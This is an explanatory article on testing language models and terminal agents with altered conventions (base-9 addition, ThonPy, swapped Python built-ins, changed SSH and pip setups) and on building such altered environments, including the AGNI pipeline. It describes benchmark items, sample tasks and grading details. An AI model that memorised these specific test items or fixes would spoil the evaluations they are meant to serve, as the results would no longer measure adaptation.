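# Testing AI agents in altered versions of familiar software: memorized fixes and adaptation

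## What is a memorized fix, and how can changing the software expose one?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a computer by issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next command. When an agent gets past an error, it may have worked out what was wrong, or it may have used a memorized fix. A memorized fix is a remedy that follows an error so often in training text that the model can supply it without diagnosing the problem. Researchers try to tell the two apart by changing how familiar software behaves, so that the usual remedy fails but the task can still be solved. In 2023 they were changing the rules of single questions, and by 2026 they were changing whole Linux systems and running agents in them.

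Software updates sometimes create the same situation by accident. SSH is the program administrators use to log in to a remote machine. Its server half, sshd, waits for connections on a numbered port, which is 22 unless someone changes it. Administrators used to change it by editing the Port line in `/etc/ssh/sshd_config` and restarting the service. Restarting is good advice for server software in general. For example, according to the documentation for NGINX, a web server, an edited configuration file takes effect only after a restart or a reload.

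In Ubuntu 22.10, a 2022 version of a popular Linux system, the developers handed the port to systemd, the program that manages services on the machine, and systemd started sshd only when a connection arrived. According to Canonical's *SSHd now uses socket-based activation (Ubuntu 22.10 and later)*, the change was meant to save at least 3 MiB of memory per machine. The port number now came from systemd's settings, but the old file was still in its usual place, with a sample Port line and no warning that editing it would do nothing. One user who replied to the announcement was baffled to find his settings ignored. To change the port, users had to create a new file in a systemd directory and put an empty `ListenStream=` line before the new port. Without the empty line, the server would listen on both the old port and the new one.

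Ubuntu 24.04 started using the old file, `sshd_config`, again by adding a helper that copies the port from it into systemd's settings, but the old advice failed again. In *Changing Port in sshd_config and restarting ssh.service without effect*, teutat3s (2024) reports changing the port to 2233, restarting the service and finding it still on port 22. The matching entry on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, is *Changing Port in sshd_config requires calling systemctl daemon-reload*. Its remedy is to run `systemctl daemon-reload`, so that systemd picks up the new setting, and then restart `ssh.socket`.

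### How an agent works at a terminal

A terminal lets a user operate a computer by typing text and reading the text it prints. A program called a shell interprets each typed line as a command. For example, `ls` lists the files in a directory, and `systemctl restart ssh` restarts the SSH service. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that this suits a language model well because output, error messages, logs and exit codes (the numbers programs use to signal success or failure) all come back as text.

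A language model on its own only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to run its commands and return the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and a few facts about the machine, such as the current directory and the shell in use. The model responds with either a final message or a request to run a command, such as `ls`. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model responds with a final message.

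Given the SSH job, an agent might read the configuration file, change the line, restart the service, check which port is open and report back. The model learns about this particular machine only through these steps. Everything else it relies on, including its idea of where SSH keeps its settings, comes from training. Researchers keep a full record of each attempt, including its commands, results and reasoning, called the trajectory.

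Scoring an agent requires tasks whose results can be checked. In Terminal-Bench, a widely used test set, each task is a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment (a sealed, disposable copy of a Linux system) and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. The script checks what the agent has done to the system. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt for one Terminal-Bench agent. The prompt includes a warning that the model's grade depends on what happens in the terminal session and not on its final response, so a model that reports moving SSH to port 2233 gets no credit if SSH isn't running there. The usual score is pass@1, the share of single attempts that complete the task. It measures the model together with its harness, the program around it, because the same model can do better or worse in a different harness.

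### One repair, two explanations

Suppose an agent edits the Port line in the SSH server's configuration file on an older Ubuntu system, finds SSH still on port 22, restarts the service and passes the test. The agent may have worked out that the running process had loaded the file before the edit and would not reread it until restarted, or it may have simply recalled the remedy. In many forum posts, the complaint "I changed the config and nothing happened" is followed by "restart it", and a model trained to continue text will readily give the same reply.

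On a system where the usual fix works, an agent runs the same command and passes whether it diagnosed the fault or recalled the fix. P(success | recall) is about equal to P(success | diagnosis), so a pass cannot show which one happened. Running a thousand more tasks does not help if the usual fix is the right one in all of them.

Reading the agent's trajectory is of limited help in spotting a memorized fix, because a model can recite a memorized explanation as easily as a memorized command. Before restarting anything, the agent may write that the service has to reload its configuration. This looks like a diagnosis, but forum posts contain the same sentence.

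Recall and diagnosis lead an agent to act differently when the usual fix is wrong. On Ubuntu 24.04, an agent that relies on recall restarts the service and gets port 22 again, while one that investigates can check which program is holding the port open. A listing of open ports can reveal the answer. One user's listing, posted in the thread under Canonical's announcement, shows systemd on the SSH port alongside sshd.

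Even this case is now a weaker test, because the same thread contains several copies of instructions for turning off the new mechanism and restoring the old behaviour. A model trained on those posts could have memorized the exception as well as the rule, which is a good reason to make a new change instead of reusing an old one.

### Changing the conditions and nothing else

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a notation for this kind of test, in which a task is a function f_w: X → Y that takes an input x to an output y under conditions w. In arithmetic, f is addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. The default conditions, w_default, are those that apply to most instances of the task in text corpora, and counterfactual conditions, w_cf,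 differ from them.

The test keeps f and x, changes w and compares the model's answers. If the model has a general procedure for addition, it should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10. If it has mostly stored base-10 sums, it should do worse in base 9. This inference requires the two versions to be about equally hard, since otherwise a drop might reflect difficulty rather than reliance on recall. Wu and colleagues admit that they cannot always arrange this, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

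"Reasoning or Reciting?" requires only that the counterfactual condition, w_cf, be less common than the default. Base-9 addition is not new, for example, and the paper doesn't claim that it was missing from the training text. The paper also doesn't treat recall as a fault in itself, since recall works well enough on familiar tasks. It presents recall and reasoning as lying on a continuum, with one model able to draw on both.

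In arithmetic, the right answer changes with w, but in a terminal task the goal stays the same and the way to reach it changes. For example, SSH should listen on port 2233 regardless of which file sets the port. The notation still works if y stands for a sequence of commands that reaches the goal. There are usually many such sequences, and any of them is correct.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's task into three parts, (I, E, G), where I is the instruction, E is the environment and G is the grader, the script that decides whether the attempt succeeded. An altered environment replaces E with E′, a copy of a familiar system in which at least one convention has changed. I and G stay the same, so the goal does too.

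A change to the software tests an agent only if it breaks an assumption behind the agent's strategy. Singh and colleagues therefore start from a successful trajectory and identify the assumptions it relied on. For example, an agent that saves its work in a directory called `/workspace` assumes that it can write there. Making the directory read-only breaks that assumption, so the agent must restore write access or find another approach. The same change would not affect an agent that never used `/workspace`. A good part of the work of building such environments goes into making sure that the change disrupts the agent's strategy and that the task can still be solved.

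### Kinds of change

Renaming a command is the mildest change. For example, the command that lists files might be called `zq` instead of `ls` but work exactly the same way. An agent that knows the new name can substitute it into its usual plan, and all its memorized fixes work again. Wu and colleagues worried about a similar shortcut in their own tests. If a logic puzzle about dogs is changed to be about headphones, a model can swap the word back and answer the puzzle it already knows.

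Redefinition makes that harder by keeping the name and changing what it does. Wu and colleagues invented a programming language, ThonPy, which matches Python except that it counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. A model can't translate every ThonPy program back to Python by subtracting one from each index, because dictionaries use the same square brackets to look up entries by key. The model has to work out what the program does under the new rule.

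One terminal environment from Singh and colleagues overrides `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. A script with the same name, placed in a directory that the shell searches first, blocks any attempt to launch the server that the task requires. The server can still be started with the original command, which remains on the machine, or in the background without `nohup`.

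A swapped default changes what a command does when the user specifies nothing, but not the command itself. The `tar` command, which bundles files into an archive, normally stores their names as given. In another of Singh and colleagues' environments, a setting called TAR_OPTIONS makes it put `raw/` in front of each name, so a later command that looks for `error.log` in the archive fails. In a third, the log files use the text encoding UTF-16 instead of UTF-8. This puts zero bytes between the letters, so an ordinary search for the word ERROR finds nothing.

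In the SSH case, as in others with moved or nonstandard files, a program reads its settings from a place the agent does not usually check. Singh and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a web service normally gets its database address from a properties file, but an environment variable (a named value that programs inherit from the shell) overrides the file. The service builds without errors but fails when started. In another of their cases, the file is in its usual place but has unusual contents. The task is to repair pip, Python's package installer, and a line in `/etc/pip.conf` stops pip from searching the package index. The obvious repair, reinstalling pip, does not remove that line.

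Removing a tool is a cruder change. The shell prints "command not found", which shows the agent that its plan needs replacing, though not what to replace it with. A tool that silently stops working gives no such evidence. After the restart on Ubuntu 24.04, for example, the service comes back up but the port is still 22. Similarly, the search through the UTF-16 logs returns zero, which is a plausible count of lines containing ERROR, so the agent won't look further unless it finds that result suspicious.

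These kinds of change overlap and could be sorted differently. Singh and colleagues group changes by whether they affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what the system permits or how the system responds. When testing for recall, what matters most is whether the agent can translate its old plan into the new conditions without understanding them, and how clearly the system shows that the old plan has failed.

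### Whether the agent knows about the change

Wu and colleagues disclose the change in the prompt, so the model reads that the numbers are in base 9 before it starts adding. Hiding the change would be unfair in a single question, because the model has no way to investigate and discover the new base. An agent at a terminal can investigate by running commands, so an undisclosed change is a fair test there, provided that the system holds enough evidence for the agent to find.

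A disclosed change tests whether the model can apply a new rule. A model that fails may be unable to apply it, or may have missed the rule and kept adding in base 10. Wu and colleagues guard against the second possibility with a comprehension check, a much simpler question under the same conditions. For base 9, they ask for the next whole number after a given one, and a model that puts 10 after 8 has at least recognized the base.

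An undisclosed change demands more. The agent has to see that something is off, trace the cause and give up its plan before it can apply any new rule, and it can fail at each of these points. To find out how much of the loss comes from discovery, Singh and colleagues score agents on three versions of a task: the original, the altered one with the original instruction, and the altered one with an instruction that states the change but offers no advice on handling it. Writing P for pass@1, they define

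adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disclosed − P_novel

In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the altered ones, and 70% of the altered ones when the instruction states the change. The adaptation gap is 30 points, and stating the change recovers 20 of them, which suggests that most of the gap came from the agent not finding out what had changed. The other 10 points were lost even though the agent knew about the change. This split is approximate, because being told of a change may also make an agent more careful in general, and because some altered tasks take more steps.

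Withholding the change from the agent is the more direct way to expose memorized fixes. An agent told that systemd must reload its settings before SSH will change ports only has to act on that information, without diagnosing the problem. Withholding the change is also closer to how people encounter such changes. Canonical announced its change to SSH, but some of the users who wrote in first noticed it when a setting had no effect.

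## What did models get wrong when familiar conventions were changed in single questions?

Researchers first tried this method on single questions, in which a model reads about the change and answers once, with no computer to experiment on. In 2023, Wu and colleagues changed the conditions of 11 tasks, and Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues swapped the names of Python's built-in functions in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. In both studies, the models did badly once the usual convention no longer applied.

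Wu and colleagues tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude (version 1.3) and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. With a few exceptions, each model did each task under default and changed conditions, both with a plain prompt and with "Let's think step by step" added, which makes a model write out its working before it answers. On most tasks the models beat random guessing under the changed conditions, so they had some general ability, but they nearly always scored lower than under the default conditions.

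### Addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16

All four models could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10. Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sums for each base and stated the base in the prompt. For base 11, the prompt also listed the digits, "0123456789A". In the unusual bases, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. This rules out sums like 12 + 13, which is 25 in all five bases, because a model could get them right while ignoring the stated base.

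The table gives the percentage of sums each model got right when it answered directly, with its score on the comprehension check in brackets.

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3 (98.0) | 23.4 (90.0) | 100.0 (100.0) | 38.4 (91.0) | 63.0 (100.0) |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.3 (96.5) | 6.6 (77.0) | 100.0 (100.0) | 3.8 (56.0) | 17.7 (95.5) |
| Claude | 22.3 (64.5) | 0.2 (47.5) | 99.8 (100.0) | 6.6 (41.0) | 32.4 (77.5) |
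| PaLM-2 | 6.4 (51.5) | 2.2 (53.5) | 98.7 (100.0) | 3.4 (72.0) | 23.4 (93.5) |

The comprehension check asked for the next whole number after a given one. Half of its 200 questions used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, which require carrying, and half used numbers ending in 0, which don't. In base 8, for example, the number after 17 is 20, but the number after 20 is 21, as in base 10. A model that kept counting in base 10 would therefore get about 50% in bases 8 and 9. PaLM-2 scored 51.5% in base 8 and 53.5% in base 9, and Claude scored 47.5% in base 9, so they may have failed at addition there only because they hadn't understood the new base.

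That explanation doesn't work for GPT-3.5 in base 8, where it answered 96.5% of the check questions correctly but only 8.3% of the sums. GPT-4 in base 9 scored 90% on the check and 23.4% on the sums. These models recognized the base but could not add reliably in it. The altered sums may be a little harder, but GPT-3.5's fall from 100% to 8.3% is a large drop to attribute to a slightly different rule for carrying.

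When answering directly, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to the usual base 10. Wu and colleagues think this is probably because bases 8 and 16 appear more often in training text. Programmers often use both, while hardly anyone uses base 9. If they are right, GPT-4's score of 82.3% in base 8 partly reflects familiarity with that base and overstates how well the model can apply a new rule.

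A task about directions shows the same effect with a convention that differs between real software libraries. In most image-processing libraries, the vertical coordinate increases down the picture, while in some plotting libraries, such as matplotlib, it increases upward. Wu and colleagues used the downward version as the default, told the model which coordinates stood for north, south, east and west, and asked it to place three objects in a room. Working step by step, GPT-4 got 98% of rooms right with the default convention. It got 71% right when north and south were swapped, which gives the matplotlib convention, and 9% when all the directions were rotated by 180 degrees, which is not a common convention.

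GPT-4 restated the rotated directions correctly in every room, so it had read the rule. Random placement would have got about 17% of rooms right. A score below that suggests the model kept placing some objects according to the usual directions, rather than being confused about where to put them.

### Python with positions counted from 1

For programming, Wu and colleagues used ThonPy, their variant of Python that counts list positions from 1. The prompt included a long explanation of the rule, a comparison with MATLAB and R, which also count from 1, and ten lines of examples. The programs came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests.

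In one version of the task, the model read a program and predicted its output. One program adds up the even numbers found at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on of a list.

The program looks only at position 1 of the list `[4, 88]`. That position holds the second element in Python, so the result is 88, but it holds the first in ThonPy, so the result is 4. The code looks the same in both languages, so a model has to apply the new rule to get 4.

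Wu and colleagues scored 113 cases in which Python and ThonPy give different outputs. Answering directly, GPT-4 got 58.4% right in Python and 18.6% in ThonPy. GPT-3.5 fell from 39.8% to 9.7%, and Claude from 35.4% to 13.3%.

The comprehension check used simple expressions, such as `"qrstu"[4]`, which gives `t` in ThonPy and `u` in Python. GPT-4 got 78.1% of these right, but GPT-3.5 got only 21.3% and Claude 31.1%. Wu and colleagues note that the check also requires running code, so it may understate how well a model understood the rule. But all three models got over 95% of the same expressions right in ordinary Python, so running code was not the obstacle. GPT-3.5 and Claude mostly kept counting from 0, even after reading ten lines of examples.

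In the other version, the model wrote the program. For 53 of the 164 problems, the standard Python solution fails its tests in ThonPy, so a model has to write something different. On those problems, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 82.5% in Python to 40.5% in ThonPy, GPT-3.5's from 68.9% to 25.1%, Claude's from 47.6% to 15.7% and PaLM-2's from 29.2% to 7.4%. With ten attempts at each problem, GPT-4 wrote at least one correct ThonPy program for 64.9% of them, so it could solve more of these problems than its pass@1 indicates.

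Over all 164 problems, GPT-4 fell only from 87.4% to 68.2%. This gap is less than half as large because most of the problems don't involve the changed rule. People building altered environments need to watch for this, because tasks that the change doesn't affect will hide its effect on the others.

The standard Python solution still passes on the 111 problems outside those 53, so a model that ignored the new rule would have lost little on them. By subtraction, GPT-4's score on these 111 fell from about 90% to 81%, and GPT-3.5's from about 76% to 50%. Reverting to Python cannot explain this loss. The models probably made corrections where the program needed none, or the long explanation of ThonPy distracted them. A drop in score after a change can therefore have causes other than recall, even in a test designed to detect recall.

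Some of the gap in the writing version also comes from a flaw in the test. The paper's sample problem asks for a function that adds up "the even elements that are at odd indices" and gives 2 as the answer for `[4, 2, 6, 7]`. In ThonPy, the odd positions of that list hold 4 and 6, so the correct answer is 10, but the tests still accept only 2. A model that correctly applied the new rule to the description would fail. This problem is one of the 53, and others may share the flaw. The prediction version avoids it because Wu and colleagues removed the descriptions and gave the functions uninformative names.

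### Step-by-step working and worked examples

Asking models to work step by step had mixed effects on their accuracy at addition. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 38.6% in base 9, from 38.4% to 56.5% in base 11 and from 63.0% to 74.0% in base 16, but fell from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8. Claude's fell from 32.4% to 6.6% in base 16, and PaLM-2's fell even in base 10, from 98.7% to 82.2%.

Wu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the losses. The phrase may lead a model to treat an easy question as a hard one and reason its way to a wrong answer. Or the model may have memorized answers without learning how to derive them, so writing out the derivation introduces errors. The second explanation fits PaLM-2's drop in base 10, where the model would have memorized the most answers, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

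Working step by step helped GPT-4 predict program outputs in both Python and ThonPy, but it helped more in Python. With it, GPT-4 reached 73.5% in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy, so the gap grew from about 40 points to about 49.

Worked examples helped much more. Wu and colleagues put up to 16 solved sums before the question, each with its reasoning written out. For 25 + 68 in base 11, the reasoning is that 5 + 8 is 12 in that base, so one writes 2 and carries 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 is 9, so the answer is 92. GPT-4's accuracy changed as follows.

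| Base | No examples | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 83.5 | 88.7 |

Accuracy in base 8 matched base 10 after one or two examples, but the other bases ended 11 to 13 points behind. A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be because those bases use letters as digits. They also argue that the gains level off towards 16 examples, so more examples alone would be unlikely to close the gap. This fits base 9, which gained under 3 points from the last eight examples, but base 11 gained over 7 and was still improving.

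Sixteen examples are too few to teach a model addition from nothing, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the knowledge it needed for base 9 when it was scoring 38.6%. The examples got it to use that knowledge. A low score on a changed rule can therefore mean that the model lacks a general procedure, or that it has one but doesn't apply it without prompting. An agent that repeats a familiar fix would need a different remedy in each case.

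### Recall and reasoning in the same answer

Models that did well under default conditions usually did well under changed ones too, and tasks that were harder in one version tended to be harder in the other. Wu and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that some of the reasoning transfers, and so conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist.

They find evidence of memorization in longer sums. As sums went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, from 56.5% to 8.9% in base 11, and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. They argue that extra digits make a sum harder to work out but not much harder to remember, so the slower decline in base 10 suggests that GPT-4 was remembering answers.

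But a model is unlikely to have memorized the sums of most of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. GPT-4 was probably also following a base-10 procedure that extensive practice had made reliable only in that base. The paper's summary allows for this, since it refers to "narrow, non-transferable procedures" and not only to stored answers. An agent's memorized fix could likewise be a routine of several sensible steps that works only while the software behaves as usual.

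### Swapped names in Python

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a much smaller change, which a program can make in one line. Python has built-in functions such as `len`, which returns the length of something, and `print`, which displays it. A programmer can reassign these names, and some popular libraries do. The paper's example begins like this:

```
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
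```

After the swap, `print` returns the length of a value and `len` displays a value. The correct way to finish the function is `len(print(x))`. Programmers would normally write `print(len(x))`, but after the swap this displays `x` and then crashes, because `len` now returns `None`, which has no length for `print` to measure.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions that had descriptions and used at least two built-ins from 559 public GitHub repositories. They began each prompt with a line that swapped two of these built-ins, followed by the function's opening and description. Each prompt had two candidate endings, the original code and the same code with the two names exchanged. They measured the probability the model assigned to each ending, without asking it to write one, and counted it correct if the exchanged version was more probable.

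Every model tested scored zero, always preferring the wrong ending to the correct one. The test covered several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, Meta's OPT, Salesforce's CodeGen and Google's FLAN-T5. In GPT-3, OPT and InstructGPT, larger models preferred the wrong ending more strongly, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The correlation between model size and error (both on logarithmic scales) was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for both OPT and InstructGPT. CodeGen, which was trained mainly on code, and FLAN-T5 showed little trend. Codex improved with size, but only two Codex models were compared. Even the other families include only a few sizes each, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

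Inverse scaling makes sense if the models were relying on what usually follows such a description. A larger model has learned those patterns more thoroughly, so it is more confident that `print(len(x))` comes next. Wu and colleagues mention a similar explanation for their task about directions, where GPT-4 had the best default score and the largest drops.

The zero may also have another cause. The wrong ending was real code from public repositories, so the models may have seen some of these functions in training and assigned the original text a high probability because they had memorized it. That would still be recall, but of individual functions rather than of what `len` and `print` normally do. Wu and colleagues' random sums are less open to this problem. The swap test also lacks a comprehension check, so a model may have failed because it did not use the first line.

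A second experiment used chat models, which do not report probabilities. Each model saw both versions of a program and had to pick the correct one. Anthropic's two models chose correctly in 10–18% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in under 4%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the models were not guessing; they usually chose the version that is correct in ordinary Python. The researchers also tried a few manual conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4, giving hints over several rounds, but still did not get the correct code.

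This failure is striking because a model could have written the function as usual and then exchanged two words, a shortcut that does not work in ThonPy. But the ThonPy prompt explained its rule in a paragraph, while the swap appeared in a line of code without comment. An agent is more likely to encounter a change as an unexplained line of code, for example in a script that redefines a command, and the chat results suggest that models from 2023 could read such a line without acting on it.

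### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues expected that people could adapt to unfamiliar conditions given enough time, and conceded that their tests might not have given the models enough room to do the same. Both studies predate reasoning models, which have that room because they are trained to write long chains of working and check them before answering.

A full rerun of either test on a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find, though one may exist, so how much of the 2023 gap remains is unknown. Current models may no longer score 23% in base 9 or always choose `print(len(x))`. Several later papers run similar tests.

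*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) returns to arithmetic in unusual bases, with questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" The study used small models trained on the output of two larger DeepSeek models, one that answers without going back over its steps and one, DeepSeek-R1, that does go back over them. The first word of the answer largely determined which style a model followed. "Okay" led to checking and revision, and "To" led straight to an answer.

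By default, the models mostly went straight to an answer on the unusual-base questions. Forcing them to begin in a way that prompted them to check their work improved performance by up to 60%. On simple factual questions, such as naming a country's capital, they tended to reason at length, which made them do worse. Nguyen and colleagues compared styles of reasoning, not bases, so their result does not measure the gap with base 10. Like the worked examples from 2023, it does show that the models could do considerably better on a changed rule than they did by default. The largest model described in the main experiment has 8 billion parameters, and bigger reasoning models may be better at recognizing when a question needs care.

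Other work keeps a familiar symbol but changes its meaning. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gives an example in ordinary Python, where a programmer can define a type of object for which `+` subtracts, so that adding 10 and 3 gives 7. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gives the model formal rules for a small C-like language and swaps or obscures its keywords, to test whether the model follows the rules or its prior knowledge. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) introduces the term "semantic override" for cases where a model reverts to the default meaning of an operator or logic gate even though the prompt has redefined it. Its 30 tasks are enough to document the error but too few to estimate its frequency very precisely.

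In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect when they only had to work out what a program would do after a stated change. They answered fewer than half of the questions correctly when they first had to infer something hidden from what the program had already done, and then apply the change. These programs follow the normal rules of their language, so the result provides little evidence about unlearning a convention. But it suggests that stating a change removes much of the difficulty, and that an agent has a harder task when it has to infer unseen facts about a system.

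*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model can predict how a running service will respond after an edit. The model sees the service's code, some earlier requests and replies, and the edit, and then predicts the replies to 40 further requests. In one case, the service is a rate limiter, which caps how much a user can request. The edit changes a 0 to a 1, which makes the service reject requests for an amount of 1. Three later requests are rejected as a result, and three more get different replies because the rejected requests no longer count towards the totals.

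Only those six of the 40 replies change, so a model that always predicts the old behavior gets 34 right, or 85%, while missing all six. Zhang therefore scores the changed replies separately, as Wu and colleagues did with their 53 ThonPy problems. Each scenario also has a companion in which the edit has no effect, to catch models that predict changes where there are none. GPT-3.5 made roughly that kind of error when it lost accuracy on the unaffected ThonPy problems.

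Zhang tested four 2026 models, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 255 scenarios in which they saw a service's edited code and predicted its replies. They predicted 54.3–61.7% of the changed replies exactly when they could see the correct replies to earlier requests, 23.2–29.0% when they could see no replies from after the edit, and 24.8–33.2% when they had to build on their own earlier predictions. Copying explains part of the difference, since repeating the latest visible reply to the same request scores 19.3% with correct replies in view and 3.3% without them. Even so, the models tracked the effects of the edit far better when they could see how the service was responding. An agent at a terminal gets some feedback of this kind every time it runs a command, but a model answering a single question gets none.

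## How is a familiar environment altered so that the usual fix fails and the task stays solvable?

In Terminal-Bench and similar test sets, each attempt starts in a fresh Docker container, which is created from an image, a stored copy of a whole file system. A text file called the Dockerfile lists the steps for building the image, such as installing packages and copying in files. To alter the environment, a builder adds a few steps to the Dockerfile. The agent doesn't have the Dockerfile, so it can learn about the change only from the files it finds in the container and from how the system behaves.

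### Putting the change into a container

When an agent types `nohup`, Bash (the usual Linux shell) goes through a list of directories, stored in a variable called PATH, and runs the first program it finds with that name. On most Linux systems `/usr/local/bin` comes before `/usr/bin` in the list, so a script saved as `/usr/local/bin/nohup` takes the place of the real program in `/usr/bin`. A wrapper like the one that Singh and colleagues used to block a server launch might look like this:

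```
#!/bin/sh
case "$*" in
  *server*) echo "nohup: Operation not permitted" >&2; exit 126 ;;
esac
exec /usr/bin/nohup "$@"
```

The script rejects any command line that contains the word "server" and passes everything else to the real `nohup`. An agent can discover the script by running `type -a nohup`, which lists both the script and the real program.

A builder can also redefine a command with a shell function, because Bash looks for functions before it searches PATH. But Bash reads `~/.bashrc`, the usual place for such functions, only in interactive sessions. The changed command would therefore run in a harness that types into an open terminal, but not in one that starts a new `bash -c` for every command. A script on PATH works in both cases, and it also affects Python programs that call the command by name. It doesn't affect commands built into Bash, such as `echo` and `cd`, so a fake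 `echo` in `/usr/local/bin` would hardly ever run.

A builder can change a default with a single line. The pip task from Singh and colleagues uses `no-index = true` in `/etc/pip.conf`. If programs read the setting from an environment variable, such as TAR_OPTIONS, the builder can set it with an ENV line in the Dockerfile, and processes in the container will inherit it. The program itself stays the same, so an agent won't discover the change by reinstalling the program or checking its version.

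Agents often run as root, the administrator account, which can normally write to a directory whatever its permissions are, so making a directory read-only with `chmod a-w /workspace` would not stop them. One solution is to run the agent as an ordinary user who owns the directory, so that writing fails until the agent runs `chmod u+w`. Another is to mount the directory read-only when the container starts. This stops root as well, but a container usually lacks the privileges to undo the mount, so the task becomes impossible if the test script accepts output only in that directory.

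Moving a file is easy, but it may not test much. Singh and colleagues give the models that build their tasks a definition under which a moved file is a weak change if one obvious look around reveals the new location. They prefer changes that upset the plan partway through, such as a permission error or a decoy that resembles the right file. Leaving the old configuration file in place after moving the real one creates such a decoy.

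The image build can change a file's format, for example by using `iconv` to convert a log from UTF-8 to UTF-16. In another task from Singh and colleagues, the first line of a script ends with an extra carriage return, an invisible character that Windows puts at the ends of lines. That line names the program that should run the script, and Linux treats the carriage return as part of the name. The script exists and has permission to run, but launching it gives the error "cannot execute: required file not found". Running it with `bash` in front works because Bash treats the first line as a comment.

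A third task asks for one configuration file for each software release in a table. The original table has a header followed by three releases, and the altered table repeats the header before the third release. A script that skips only the first line therefore creates a fourth file, `release-version.json`, for a release that doesn't exist. Altering the input comes close to changing the task, and the correct answer stays the same only because a header isn't a release.

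### What an altered task has to satisfy

The goal and the standard for reaching it must stay the same. Singh and colleagues allow mechanical edits to the test script, such as a new path for a file that has moved, but not a change in what counts as success. The test script often runs in the same container as the agent, so the change to the environment can interfere with the script too. In the pip task, one agent left the `no-index` line in place, and the test script's setup then failed, so the tests never ran. That agent had not finished the repair, but similar interference could fail correct work. If an agent turns TAR_OPTIONS off for its own commands and builds a correct archive, the test could still fail because the script unpacks the archive with TAR_OPTIONS on.

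Builders can check their test scripts by running them on results known to be right or wrong. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 tasks that each require one Bash program, ran its test scripts on correct final states and on 197 versions damaged by deleting files, adding stray ones or altering the Git history. The scripts accepted all the correct states and rejected all the damaged ones. The paper also found that between 23.4% and 47.0% of failing runs ended with exit code 0, which normally signals success, so a test script that relied on exit codes would have passed those runs.

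The usual fix must fail in the altered environment, and a different one must work. A builder can check both by running the old solution and then a new one written for the changed system. However, agents may know other versions of the usual fix that this check doesn't cover.

The agent must also be able to find evidence of the change from inside the container. Singh and colleagues forbid hints in the instruction, README files and comments, so the evidence has to come from error messages, settings, unexpected output or the state of the files.

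Evidence that the usual fix has failed can be indirect, as in a Git task where the agent has to recover lost edits to a website, including an updated biography that mentions Stanford. Normally, Git would report a conflict between the old and new biographies and leave it for the agent to resolve. In the altered version, a Git feature called rerere reuses an earlier decision to keep the old text and marks the file as ready to save. Git prints a notice about this, but the agent has to read the biography to see that the update is missing. The altered version also has a simplified project history and a named shortcut to the lost edits. These may make part of the task easier, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of rerere.

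### How AGNI builds altered tasks

Singh and colleagues automated this work with a pipeline called AGNI, short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fills every role in it, from attempting the tasks to designing the changes and judging the results. The original tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2 and two other sets of terminal tasks, Endless Terminals and TB-Lite. For each task, AGNI goes through these steps:

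1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails, because a score of zero cannot fall any further.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the task files, the reference solution and the eight trajectories, each marked as a pass or a fail. It lists the assumptions behind the strategies, with evidence for each one and an account of what an agent would have to notice if the assumption stopped holding.
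3. GPT-5.5 proposes five changes for each applicable category of assumption. It scores each proposal from 1 to 5 for how easily it could be built and for how much it should alter the agent's behavior. AGNI filters the proposals by these scores and removes near-duplicates.
4. GPT-5.5 builds the altered environment and writes an adapted reference solution. AGNI runs the old and new solutions there, and keeps the change only if the old one fails and the new one passes. GPT-5.5 gets one chance to repair an environment that doesn't build or an adapted solution that doesn't work.
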